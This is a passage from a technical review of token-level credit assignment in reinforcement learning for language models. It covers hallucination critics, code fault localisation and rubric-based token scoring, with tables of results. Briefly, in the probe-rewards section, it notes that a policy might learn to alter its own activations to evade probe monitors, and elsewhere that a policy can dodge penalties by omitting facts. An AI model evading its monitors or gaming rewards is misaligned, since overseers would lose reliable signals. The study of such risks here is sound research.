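BALTO's critic is Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a general model that the researchers prompted but did not train further. It first lists the checkable claims in the answer, such as figures, dates, names and statements of cause and effect. For each claim, it finds the matching sentence in the documents, compares the two, and decides whether the claim is correct, contradicts the documents or has no basis in them.

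If a claim is wrong, the critic also copies the shortest piece of the answer that contains the error, such as "11.4%" in the earlier sentence about revenue. A program then searches the answer for the copied text, first for an exact match and then for matches that ignore formatting, spaces and punctuation, so the error is still marked if the critic misquotes it slightly. If the critic can't isolate the error, the program treats the whole claim as wrong.

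Each token is labeled wrong, supported, or neutral. Wrong tokens are those in the copied pieces, and supported tokens are those in correct claims. All other tokens are neutral, including the correct words around an error, such as "total revenue declined by".

Asking the critic for the exact error adds little work, because it has to find the error anyway to judge the claim. The researchers measured an extra 0.12 seconds per answer and estimate that this lengthens training by about 1%.

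### Balancing the penalty

Each wrong token gets an advantage of −1. Each supported token gets an advantage equal to the number of wrong tokens divided by the number of supported ones, and neutral tokens get 0. In an answer with 3 wrong, 60 supported and 37 neutral tokens, each supported token gets 3/60 = +0.05, so the advantages sum to zero (3 × (−1) + 60 × 0.05 = 0). The program divides the update by the 63 wrong and supported tokens, so neutral text doesn't dilute the penalty.

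These weights are used directly as advantages, without a value function or any comparison between answers, so the policy can learn even from a group in which all eight answers contain errors. Every token in an answer with no errors gets 0, so adding safe claims to a correct answer earns no reward. The positive weights are small only when errors are rare. For example, with 6 wrong tokens and 2 supported ones, each supported token would get +3.

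The researchers describe the rule as moving probability from unsupported content to supported content. Strictly, probability moves only between the alternatives at a single position, so probability taken from "11.4%" cannot go to a correct date elsewhere in the answer. The policy's predictions at every position depend on the same parameters, so repeatedly penalizing wrong figures could make the policy less likely to give any figures. The positive weights may help mainly by offsetting this side effect.

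### Fixed rewards for statements

*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) introduced RLFH, an earlier method that uses the policy as its own critic. The policy splits its answer into single-fact statements and checks each one against Wikipedia passages. For Qwen2.5-7B, a correct statement gets a fixed reward of +0.45, an unverifiable one −1.0 and a wrong one −1.7, multiplied by a factor for the statement's importance. RLFH assigns this reward to the statement's last token, and PPO spreads some of it to earlier tokens.

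With these values, a statement of ordinary importance has a positive expected reward only if it has at least a 79% chance of being right. A policy could respond by saying very little, so Wen and colleagues also reward each sentence for useful content, whether or not it is true. If a sentence makes one statement rated four out of five for usefulness, this bonus is about 0.83, and the break-even chance of being right falls to about 40%. These thresholds depend on numbers that the researchers chose by hand, whereas BALTO's positive weights adjust to the number of errors in each answer.

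Wen and colleagues also tested how much the position of the reward matters. They compared combining the rewards into one total for the answer with placing them at the end of each sentence or each statement. The table shows the share of statements that were correct, averaged over three test sets.

| Policy | Before training | One total | Per sentence | Per statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.638 | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.668 |
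| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.639 | 0.647 | 0.669 | 0.686 |

The gains are modest, but they increase for both policies when the penalties are placed more finely. Some of the improvement came from answering fewer requests and stating fewer facts. On biography requests, Qwen2.5-7B answered 73% before training and 59% afterward. Wrong facts per answer fell from 23.1 to 15.5, and correct ones from 20.9 to 17.5.

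### Changing the sign of an answer's advantage

Li and Ng's FSPO method (*The Hallucination Dilemma*, 2025) keeps GRPO's advantage for the whole answer and uses the critic to decide its sign in each sentence. The critic, a small model that specializes in comparing a sentence with a source, labels each sentence as supported (+1), contradicted (−1) or neutral (0). The answer's reward is the average of these labels, plus 1 if the final answer is correct. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages as usual.

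If an answer has an advantage of −0.8, its supported sentences get +0.8, while its contradicted and neutral sentences keep −0.8. In an answer with an advantage of +0.8, only the contradicted sentences change sign. The critic's labels therefore determine the direction of each update but not its size. A false sentence in an answer that scores close to the group's average might get a weight of only −0.05, while BALTO would give the wrong tokens −1 in any answer.

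Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 questions with Wikipedia evidence and 8,000 mathematics problems. The share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. On a mathematics test and HaluEval-QA, in which a model picks the correct one of two supplied answers, FSPO also did better than GRPO with the same combined reward but no change of sign. The sentence-level adjustment therefore seems to have helped, but neither test measures unsupported statements in the policy's own writing. FSPO's reasoning did have higher factuality scores than plain GRPO's, at a similar length.

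### Results on three sets of documents

*BALTO* tests its method on FinLLM-Eval, RAGTruth and ConFiQA. RAGTruth contains several kinds of tasks based on documents. ConFiQA contains documents with deliberately altered facts, so an answer that follows the document may be false.

They scored answers on two measures. Faithfulness is the share of answers with no unsupported claims. Informativeness is the share with at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer to the same question. The combined score is the product of the two. Each cell in the table gives faithfulness, informativeness and the combined score, all in percent. "GRPO" is the version that rewards an answer for the share of its claims that are correct.

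| Policy and training | FinLLM-Eval | RAGTruth | ConFiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 34.6 / 100 / 34.6 | 40.4 / 100 / 40.4 | 68.2 / 100 / 68.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 91.7 / 51.1 / 46.9 | 92.0 / 73.8 / 67.9 | 94.5 / 95.2 / 90.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, FSPO | 59.4 / 82.0 / 48.7 | 73.1 / 84.9 / 62.1 | 94.8 / 97.3 / 92.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, BALTO | 92.5 / 57.9 / 53.6 | 98.4 / 71.1 / 70.0 | 97.5 / 96.2 / 93.8 |
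| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 57.1 / 100 / 57.1 | 62.2 / 100 / 62.2 | 80.3 / 100 / 80.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 78.2 / 43.6 / 34.1 | 93.1 / 50.9 / 47.4 | 88.0 / 92.8 / 81.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, FSPO | 77.4 / 42.9 / 33.2 | 87.3 / 57.3 / 50.0 | 95.8 / 98.5 / 94.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, BALTO | 88.7 / 42.1 / 37.3 | 94.0 / 56.7 / 53.3 | 99.0 / 96.2 / 95.2 |

BALTO had the highest faithfulness in all six comparisons and the highest combined score of any trained version. The same was true for Llama-3.1-8B on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval. The three training methods in the table used the same critic to extract and judge claims, so the differences come mainly from how each turned the judgments into weights. The FSPO here is the researchers' own version, which changes the sign claim by claim.

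Some of the leads are very small. The FinLLM-Eval percentages in the table all correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 133, so the test set probably had 133 questions. If so, BALTO's lead over GRPO in faithfulness on the larger model (92.5% against 91.7%) amounts to a single answer. The lead on RAGTruth (98.4% against 92.0%) is more convincing.

### Positive weights and narrow spans

The researchers then changed parts of the method one at a time, training Qwen3-8B on FinLLM-Eval.

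| Version | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALTO | 92.5 | 57.9 | 53.6 |
| No positive weights | 78.2 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| Positive weights halved | 87.5 | 43.4 | 38.0 |
| Positive weights doubled | 90.2 | 54.1 | 48.8 |
| Positive weights fixed at +0.3 | 40.6 | 62.4 | 25.3 |
| Positive weights fixed at +1 | 49.6 | 77.4 | 38.4 |
| Penalty on the whole wrong claim | 82.4 | 46.8 | 38.6 |

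With penalties alone, the policy made fewer claims, as the researchers expected, but more of its answers contained errors, so rewarding supported text seems to help the policy get facts right as well as state more of them. The combined score fell on the other two datasets too, from 93.8 to 84.2 on ConFiQA and from 70.0 to 55.0 on RAGTruth.

Fixed positive weights caused the opposite problem. In the example with 60 supported tokens, a weight of +0.3 adds up to +18, against −3 for the errors. Most of the update then rewards the policy for making claims, and faithfulness was only six points above the untrained model's. Surprisingly, +1 did better than +0.3 on both measures, which may reflect chance differences between training runs.

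The researchers did not run RLFH, so they present the fixed weights as a test of its design. The fixed weights only partly resemble that design, because RLFH penalizes a wrong statement almost four times as much as it rewards a correct one, gives one reward per statement instead of one per token, and has a separate reward for useful content.

Penalizing whole claims cut the combined score by 15 points. The simplest explanation is that the policy became less likely to write the correct words around each error. The larger update may also have contributed. If 3 wrong tokens belong to a 12-token claim, penalizing the whole claim raises the number of penalized tokens from 3 to 12 and the weight on each of the 60 supported tokens from +0.05 to +0.2, so the total penalty and the total reward both quadruple.

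### Fewer claims after training

Informativeness fell sharply on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval. With BALTO, only 42.1% of Qwen3-4B's answers on FinLLM-Eval had as many claims as the untrained model's. The untrained 4B model had a higher combined score than any trained version, by 8.9 points on RAGTruth and 19.8 on FinLLM-Eval.

The comparison favors the untrained model more than it appears to, because the informativeness measure compares that model's answers with themselves, which gives it 100% by definition. If the model answered again with random sampling, the new answers would be as likely to have fewer claims than the old ones as to have more. For long answers, which seldom tie, its informativeness might be only slightly above 50%. The untrained 4B model's combined score on FinLLM-Eval would then be around 30 instead of 57.1, below BALTO's 37.3.

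The informativeness measure also counts the untrained model's false claims. If that model makes 20 claims, 2 of them false, a trained policy that drops only those 2 scores 0 on that question. Counting supported claims would show whether training removed useful information or just errors.

Answers will probably still become somewhat less complete, because BALTO's rule doesn't reward completeness. An answer with no claims and an answer with 20 correct ones both get advantages of 0. The policy can avoid penalties either by learning the right figure or by leaving it out.

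### One critic for training and testing

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B both marked the errors during training and judged faithfulness in the test, so its scores have the same weakness as xCOMET's scores for translations. After training, Qwen3-8B scored 98.4% on RAGTruth, compared with 96.3% for the much larger Claude Opus 4.8, but only Qwen3-8B had trained on that critic's judgments.

Human annotators checked the critic on 90 samples, 30 from each dataset.

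| Task | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Finding claims | 98.4% | 88.8% |
| Judging claims hallucinated | 81.3% | 92.4% |
| Finding the wrong tokens in a hallucinated claim | 94.6% | 89.8% |

Nearly one in five of the claims that the critic judged hallucinated was supported. During training, these false marks penalize correct facts, and in a separate experiment by the researchers, false marks did more harm than missed errors. An error has to pass all three stages to be penalized in the right place, so fewer errors are penalized correctly than the high recall of each stage suggests. If the stages fail independently, about 74% of wrong tokens pass all three.

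Three other measures did not use this critic. On one of them, ConFiQA, a program checked whether each answer matched the altered fact in the document or the real-world fact. BALTO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 70.6 to 80.2, while GRPO raised it to 74.4 and FSPO lowered it to 66.4. These scores support the main result.

Qwen3-4B's score rose only from 36.8 to 38.6. A score below 50 means answers matched the real-world fact more often than the document's, yet the critic rated 99.0% of this policy's answers faithful. Either the critic missed many answers that did not follow the document, or the program misclassified answers that mentioned both facts, which it does not count as following the document.

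DeepSeek-V3.2 also judged whole answers on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval. Rival methods won fewer than half of their comparisons with BALTO in 11 of 12 settings. The exception was GRPO on FinLLM-Eval with the 4B model, which the judge preferred 57.7% of the time. Ties count against the rival, so results such as 46.6% for FSPO may not show a preference for BALTO. The judge did not compare the trained policies with the untrained ones.

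The third measure is word overlap with reference answers on MT-RAG, a set of conversations based on documents. BALTO raised recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, from 44.7% to 47.4%, while GRPO lowered it slightly to 44.4%. At least on this dataset, BALTO doesn't seem to have improved faithfulness by leaving out information needed to answer the questions.

### Cheaper detectors

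Computing rewards, which includes running the 35-billion-parameter critic, took about a third of BALTO's training time. The method also requires documents that contain the answer. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) criticizes methods such as FSPO and RLFH for a similar dependence on outside knowledge. Detectors that score every token directly could shorten the reward computation, and some need no documents.

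In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. As the model writes, the probe estimates the probability that each token belongs to an invented name, date or citation. This adds almost no computation. Claude 4 Sonnet labeled the training data by looking up each name or date on the web. The training also encourages the probe to react to the most telling token in a span, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". BALTO similarly narrows a claim to "11.4%".

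The best probes found about 70% of invented items while flagging 10% of genuine ones. If one item in ten were invented, such a probe would flag 7 invented items and 9 genuine ones in every 100, so more than half of its flags would be false. A stricter threshold would reduce the false flags but miss more errors. The probes also detect conflicts with general knowledge, not with a particular document. Obeso and colleagues note that the probes can miss a false relationship between two real things. A real revenue figure attached to the wrong year would be such an error.

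In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained separate detectors with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The detectors score every token without writing reasoning, so they are much faster than a prompted critic. Four prompted language models supplied the training labels, which at first covered only mistakes in mathematics. On wrong solutions from the MATH-500 benchmark, the smallest detector had an F1 of 64, compared with 55 for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model QwQ and 71 for OpenAI's o4-mini.

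The smallest detector also marked about 5% of the tokens in correct solutions as errors, and the largest about 1%. In text like the FinLLM-Eval answers, where under 3% of tokens are wrong, a 5% false-mark rate would produce more false marks than correct ones. The detectors may also need new training data for each task. Min and colleagues raised the largest one's F1 on a set of programming problems from 49 to 74 by adding code to its training.

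In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the company Goodfire used rewards from probes to train the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to repair its own errors. When a probe flags a claim, the model chooses whether to keep, retract or correct it, and other probes estimate whether the repair worked. Computing these rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,818. They estimate that using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search instead would have cost $344,064.

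The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 35 came from placing the repairs in the text, which made later errors less common, and 13 came from the repairs themselves. The other 10 came from the policy making fewer errors without help, and only these are comparable to BALTO's results. The average answer had 63.4 checkable claims after training and 63.6 before, so these 10 points did not come from saying less.

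The experiment rewarded the policy for good repairs rather than penalizing wrong tokens, so it doesn't show how well probes would work as critics in BALTO. But it does address one risk of using them that way, which is that a policy trained against a probe of its own activations could learn to change the activations instead of correcting the errors. Prasad and colleagues therefore ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, and found no sign that the policy had learned to evade them.

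## Locating the fault in program code

A critic that checks an answer against documents has to judge each claim by reading it, but program code can be checked by running it. Tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its results with the correct ones. They reliably show that a program fails, but they don't show which line is at fault.

Suppose the policy writes a 40-line function that calculates the price of an order. Delivery costs 5 and should be free for orders of 50 or more, but line 22 has "if total > 50" instead of ">=". The function passes nine of its ten tests and fails the one with an order of exactly 50, for which it returns 55. The function doesn't crash, and the test checks the price only after the function has finished, so the error message might not point to any line inside it.

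Even when an error message names a line, the fault may be elsewhere. *Verifiers in the Loop* (2026) examined 67 programs that a model had translated from another programming language and that compiled only after repairs. In 45 of them, the repairs changed a line before the one named in the first compiler error message. Some of those changes may have been unnecessary, so this count is only a rough measure.

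Text2Grad improved on PPO even though its critic read programs without running them. Other methods run the program and use its behavior to find the fault.

### Comparing a program with a correct one

*Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (Kumar, Kumar and Gupta, 2026) introduces EGCA, a method that runs a faulty program alongside a known correct solution and looks for the first point where they behave differently. The policy writes 16 programs for each problem. Each program's reward is the share of tests it passes, or zero if it breaks certain structural rules, such as which data structures it may use. A language model derives these rules from the correct solution.

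EGCA then sorts the programs into four kinds and decides which tokens to update.

| Program | Share of programs | Tokens updated |
|---|---|---|
| Passes all tests and follows the rules | 45% | all |
| Doesn't compile, or crashes | 8% | those at the reported error |
| Breaks a rule, or is built too differently from the correct solution | 12% | all |
| Runs but fails a test | 35% | the block where it first goes wrong |

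For the last kind, EGCA divides each program into about 12 blocks on average. It runs both programs on the first input that the faulty one gets wrong and records their states after every block. In the delivery example, suppose lines 21 to 23 form one block that sets the fee. The two programs have the same state before this block, but after it the fee is 5 in the faulty program and 0 in the correct one.

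Execution, not the critic, therefore establishes that the program fails. It also produces the two records, which the critic, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, compares to pick the earliest block where they differ. Kumar and colleagues use a language model because a mechanical comparison can't reliably connect a difference between the records to the faulty code.

A program's advantage is its reward minus the group average. If the delivery function scores 0.9 in a group that averages 0.96, its advantage is −0.06. GRPO would spread this over all the tokens, so each token in a 400-token function would get −0.00015. EGCA divides it among the 30 tokens in lines 21 to 23, which get −0.002 each, and gives the rest 0.

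The lines after the block get no penalty because they may be correct code that received a wrong value. For example, if line 38 adds the fee to the total, it gives a wrong result for an order of 50, but changing line 38 would not fix the fault. The drawback is that EGCA does not penalize a second, unrelated fault further down until the policy has learned to avoid the first.

A more serious problem is that EGCA doesn't check whether the advantage is negative. If the other programs in the group are worse and the average is only 0.6, the delivery function's advantage is +0.3. EGCA then gives each token in the faulty block +0.01, which makes the wrong ">" more likely. GRPO would also reinforce it, but only about one-thirteenth as strongly.

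### Results and controls

Kumar and colleagues trained a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model and tested it on the HumanEval and MBPP programming problems. StepCoder, an earlier method in the table, leaves out code that the tests never ran. CodeRL+ adds a training objective about how programs behave when they run.

| Training | HumanEval (%) | MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 65.4 |
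| GRPO | 79.0 | 67.4 |
| StepCoder | 78.7 | 67.0 |
| CodeRL+ | 81.6 | 67.4 |
| EGCA | 82.1 | 68.9 |
| EGCA, last differing block | 80.2 | 67.5 |
| EGCA, random block | 79.6 | 67.1 |
| EGCA, 1.5-billion-parameter critic | 78.9 | 66.1 |
| EGCA, Claude 4.5 Sonnet as critic | 83.7 | 67.8 |

On HumanEval, EGCA beat GRPO by 3.1 points, or about five of the 164 problems, and CodeRL+ by less than one problem. The most useful control keeps the update narrow but applies it to a random block, and most of the gain disappears. StepCoder barely helps, probably because a program that runs to the end executes most of its code, including the correct parts.

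The paper argues that the policy isn't simply learning to program from the critic. Its main evidence is that a policy trained with the 1.5-billion-parameter critic scored 78.9% on HumanEval, while that critic scored 70.7% when it wrote programs itself. But the policy had already scored 78.6% before training, and it did slightly worse with this critic than with plain GRPO. Instead, the result shows that EGCA needs a critic that can read the records well. Fine-tuning on programs written by the teacher model lowered the HumanEval score to 60.9%, which is better evidence against copying.

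Training with EGCA takes 18% longer than with GRPO, and every training problem must already have a correct solution.

### Is credit assignment the main bottleneck?

Kumar and colleagues claim that once a model writes nearly correct programs, the main obstacle is credit assignment rather than sparse reward, which gives too little information about how good each program is. Their results show that credit assignment matters. Two other methods with more detailed rewards scored 77.9% and 76.3% on HumanEval, both below GRPO, which fits the claim. But no experiment changes only how much information the reward carries, so the results don't show that credit assignment matters more than sparse reward.

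*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varies both the feedback and the reward while training a model to write small web applications. A critic reads the code, lists unmet requirements and marks the code likely to be responsible. The model passed 26.85% of benchmark tasks before reinforcement learning, and 27.00% after training with a reward only for applications that met every requirement. A graded reward with partial credit raised this to 33.00%, and giving the marked code extra weight raised it to 41.25%.

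The marks thus added 8.25 points, and the graded reward added 6. But the marks probably depend on the graded reward, because they only multiply GRPO's advantage, which is zero when all the scores in a group are equal. The multipliers also make the total update larger, by up to three times on marked tokens, so some of the marks' gain may come from stronger updates.

This method avoids EGCA's problem with positive advantages. In a below-average application, code marked as faulty gets three times the usual penalty. In an above-average one, marked code keeps its normal weight and unmarked code gets 1.2 times the normal weight. Jin and colleagues also tried penalizing marked code in every application, however good the rest was, and the pass rate was 37.00%.

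Credit assignment plays a smaller role in results from program repair, where the policy writes a patch for faulty software. In *BoostAPR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning with one score per patch raised the share of solved problems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real Python bugs, from 23.4% to 38.3%. Dividing the score among the edited lines raised it to 40.7%. On Java bugs, which were not in the training data, the two gains were 4.3 and 5.6 points. In each case, the first gain measures the effect of reinforcement learning as a whole, not the effect of a denser reward.

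*BoostAPR* learns which lines matter partly from stack traces, the lists of function calls in progress when an error occurs. If a failing patch changed a line on that list, the line gets a bad label. Without a usable trace, the labels come from cruder rules. Human checkers agreed with 82% of the trace-based labels and 64% of the others. The line scores improved results by 3.6 points where training had provided good traces for similar bugs, and by 1.1 points elsewhere.

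Together, these experiments support a weaker claim than Kumar and colleagues make, namely that finding the fault helps once the reward can distinguish better programs from worse ones. In EGCA's own setting, 45% of programs were already correct, so most groups probably contained both passing and failing programs, and sparse reward may indeed have been a minor problem.

### Crediting the code that worked

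Like Text2Grad's critic, EGCA can't mark code that the policy never wrote, such as a missing check for an empty list. It can only penalize the block that ran instead.

*Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by tracing successes. A program plays browser games that the policy has written, and another model judges whether each click or key press had the right effect. When one did, the browser's record of function calls shows which code produced the effect. That code gets up to 1.5 times the usual weight if the game scores above the group average, and as little as half the usual penalty if it scores below. A final adjustment keeps the average weight unchanged.

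This raised the score on a set of small games from 70.3 to 75.3, but barely changed accuracy on ordinary web pages (56.8% and 56.9%). The policy reached a similar reward in about 1.84 times fewer training steps. The method can't identify the missing code either, but it reduces the penalty on code that worked.

### Labels from users' replies

Tests cover only what someone thought to check. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) instead used feedback from the people who had asked for the code, who were senior engineers at the company using a coding assistant in their daily work. An engineer's next message often shows whether the assistant's response was good. For example, "Verification passed" is a positive sign, and "The height is still not restricted" is a negative one.

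A language model labeled the responses in 535,737 of these exchanges, judging each by the message that followed. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Satisfied engineers usually moved on to the next request, and the model had instructions to choose neutral when in doubt.

The training method, span-level KTO, gets its name from Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. A span here is everything the assistant wrote in response to one request, which could be hundreds of lines. For each positive or negative span S, the method computes an implicit reward:

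r(S) = Σₜ [log π(yₜ) − log π_ref(yₜ)]

Here π(yₜ) is the probability the policy gives to token t after the preceding text, and π_ref(yₜ) is the probability given by a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The reward starts at zero and falls to about −42 if training lowers the probability of every token in a 400-token span by 10%.

The loss for a negative span is −λ · σ(−β(r(S) − z)), where z is a running average of the spans' rewards and σ is a curve that flattens toward 0 and 1. Training pushes r(S) below the average, with equal force on every token in the span, and the push weakens as the curve flattens. At β = 0.01, the best setting, the push is less than a fifth of its initial strength when r(S) is 300 below the average. For positive spans, the sign inside σ changes, so training pushes r(S) up.

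Neutral spans get ordinary fine-tuning, so the policy learns to imitate them, including any errors the engineer overlooked. In most methods covered so far, an unmarked token gets a reward of zero instead.

On SWE-bench Verified, the policy solved 59.8% of problems, compared with 54.2% after fine-tuning on all the responses equally. On an internal benchmark, the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, span-level KTO scored 47.8%, fine-tuning on all the responses scored 41.8%, and fine-tuning without the negative spans scored 37.2%, so discouraging the rejected responses worked much better than ignoring them. The Qwen Team compared the method only with forms of fine-tuning, not with KTO on whole conversations, so the results don't show how much labeling each response separately contributed.

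### Training on marks made earlier

Span-level KTO works offline on existing text, whereas EGCA marks new programs as the policy writes them. Offline marks can use information that arrives later, such as an engineer's complaint or a successful repair. But they have the same drawbacks as the human marks that Zhang and colleagues used for translation. The marked errors may not be ones the policy makes, and the loss itself must limit repeated penalties.

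*IterPref* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses much narrower offline marks. GPT-4o writes a program, runs tests and repairs the program until it passes. Comparing the faulty and corrected versions then identifies the changed lines. Training uses a modified form of Direct Preference Optimization to make the whole corrected program more likely and only the changed lines of the faulty one less likely.

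The average score of the seven-billion-parameter CodeQwen1.5 on HumanEval, MBPP and a harder version of each rose from 77.7% to 82.2%. Including one or two extra lines on each side of the marked ones lowered the average to 76.4%, below the untrained model's score. Fine-tuning on the corrected programs alone reached 80.8%, so most of the gain came from good examples rather than penalties. These examples had to be complete programs, because when the policy learned only from the changed lines of both versions, it could no longer write working programs.

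The table shows what each method would penalize in the delivery function if the function scored below the group average or a user complained about it.

| Method | Penalized code | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | the whole function | 400 |
| StepCoder | every line that the tests ran | up to 400 |
| Jin and colleagues | the whole function, with line 22 at triple weight | 400 |
| EGCA | lines 21 to 23 | 30 |
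| *IterPref* | line 22 | 10 |
| Span-level KTO | everything the assistant wrote for that request | 400 or more |

A user might write that delivery should be free for an order of exactly 50, which almost identifies the faulty line. Span-level KTO reduces that message to one negative label for the entire response.

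## Tracing failed rubric criteria to tokens

Users can complain about an answer only after seeing it, but for many writing tasks, developers know the requirements beforehand and can write them as a rubric, a list of separate criteria. During training, a judge checks every answer against each criterion. A simple program can check word limits and forbidden words, but a language model has to judge tone or content.

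Suppose a shop trains a policy to write product descriptions. For a folding bike, the rubric requires at most 80 words, forbids the word "cheap", and requires the bike's weight. The policy writes 100 words, uses "cheap" once, and includes "weighs only 11 kilograms", so it meets the weight criterion and fails the other two.

Standard rubric training turns these results into one number. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) describes two common ways to do this. An all-or-nothing score is 1 if an answer meets every criterion and 0 otherwise, so this description gets 0. If every answer in a GRPO group breaks some criterion, they all get 0 and the policy learns nothing. The other score is the share of criteria met, which is one third here. A short description that uses "cheap" and omits the weight also gets one third, although its faults are different. With either score, all 100 words of this description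 get the same advantage.

Training on an answer's total score often pushes part of the answer in the wrong direction. *CoCA* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions and compared each answer's total with its results on individual criteria. In about half of the answers, the total had the opposite sign from at least one criterion, so training could reinforce a failure or penalize a success.

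### Which tokens a criterion concerns

*Rubrics to Tokens* uses programs and a judge model, DeepSeek-V3, to decide whether the answer meets each criterion. A separate, smaller relevance model, with three or four billion parameters, then reads one criterion and the answer, and estimates the probability that each token is relevant to that criterion.

The relevance model was trained on about 63,000 examples in which a stronger language model had copied out the relevant text. Many of these examples had to contain failures, which the researchers produced in two ways. They prompted GPT-5.2 to break one criterion with the smallest possible edit, such as changing "an affordable bike" to "a cheap bike", so the two versions differ in little except the fault. They also removed one criterion from prompts and had a small model answer them, which often led to a more natural failure.

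Before copying any text, the labeling model classifies the criterion as global (about the whole answer) or local (about a particular part). The classification determines which tokens count as relevant.

| Criterion | Relevant tokens if met | Relevant tokens if broken |
|---|---|---|
| Global ("at most 80 words") | all | all |
| Local, requires something ("give the weight") | the text that meets it | none |
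| Local, forbids something ("don't use 'cheap'") | none | the forbidden text |

The global label can discard an error's location even when it is easy to find. In one of the paper's examples, an answer that should be entirely in capitals contains a few lowercase words. The relevance model marks the whole answer, although a program could have found those words exactly.

### Combining token and answer scores

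For each criterion, the program multiplies each token's relevance probability by +1 if the answer met the criterion and by −1 if it did not. It then subtracts the mean of these values over the answer's tokens and divides by their standard deviation. Finally, it averages each token's results over all criteria, halves that average, and adds the ordinary GRPO advantage of the whole answer.

If each word in the bike description is one token and the relevance model is perfect, "cheap" starts at −1 and the other words at 0. Normalization changes these to −9.95 and +0.10. For the weight criterion, the four relevant words get +4.90 and the others −0.20. For the word limit, every token starts at −1, so subtracting the average leaves 0 everywhere. The excess length therefore affects the policy only through the score for the whole answer, which is reasonable because cutting any 20 words would fix it.

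After averaging and halving, "cheap" gets −1.69, each word about the weight gets +0.83, and each other word gets −0.02. These values sum to zero, so they only shift credit within the answer. They also don't depend on the other answers in the group, so the policy can still learn to avoid "cheap" even if every answer scores 0.

The researchers also tried normalizing over all tokens in the group, as CAPO does, but normalizing within each answer did better in 20 of 21 comparisons.

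As in CAPO, dividing by the standard deviation gives rare marks very large values. A single forbidden word in a 400-token answer would get about −20. The formula also enlarges meaningless differences. If the relevance model gave one word a probability of 0.03 and all the others 0.01, that word would get the same −9.95 as a word that certainly matched, unless the code sets a minimum for the standard deviation.

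### Results and the test of simple extraction

The table gives the percentage of prompts in four instruction-following benchmarks for which the answer met every criterion. Both trained versions used the all-or-nothing score.

| Policy and training | IFEval | IFBench | MulDimIF | AdvancedIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 83.4 | 31.0 | 56.1 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, answer score only | 83.0 | 33.0 | 74.3 | 47.3 |
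| Qwen3-4B, with token scores | 85.2 | 34.7 | 76.8 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 69.7 | 25.9 | 51.1 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, answer score only | 79.7 | 32.0 | 69.4 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with token scores | 82.3 | 32.3 | 71.8 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 70.6 | 21.8 | 35.4 | 33.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, answer score only | 76.2 | 24.2 | 66.8 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, with token scores | 79.5 | 26.2 | 68.6 | 38.0 |

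Token scores added 1.8 points on average. They added 3.2 points when the answer score was the share of criteria met, partly because training Llama on that score alone became unstable. Two other baselines, Direct Preference Optimization and fine-tuning on answers from Gemini 3 Pro, did much worse than reinforcement learning on MulDimIF. The relevance model increased computing time by 8.5%.

Some of the individual gains may be due to chance. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained similar Qwen models several times, and the models' IFBench scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.0 to 2.6 points. The gains are more convincing together, because token scores helped in all 24 comparisons across the three policies, four benchmarks and two kinds of answer score.

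To test the labeling rules, the researchers trained another relevance model on labels from a simpler prompt. Under this prompt, the labeler picks the most relevant text without first sorting criteria into global and local. It must pick specific segments even if the entire answer seems related, so when a description is too long, it might mark an arbitrary sentence. The results are for Qwen3-4B.

| Token weights | IFEval | IFBench | MulDimIF | AdvancedIF |
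|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.4 | 33.0 | 61.8 | 46.5 |
| Equal | 83.0 | 33.0 | 74.3 | 47.3 |
| Simple extraction | 85.0 | 31.0 | 75.1 | 46.2 |
| Global and local labels | 85.2 | 34.7 | 76.8 | 47.5 |

The full labels did best on all four benchmarks. Simple extraction did better than equal weights on two and worse on the other two. Random weights reduced the IFEval score well below the untrained model's, whereas random marks in Cao and colleagues' experiments merely failed to help. Normalization here gives even random weights a large effect.

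### Locating credit without quoting text

In CoCA, a judge checks which criteria the answer met, and the policy's own predictions determine which tokens get the credit. CoCA uses no relevance model and doesn't require any model to quote the answer.

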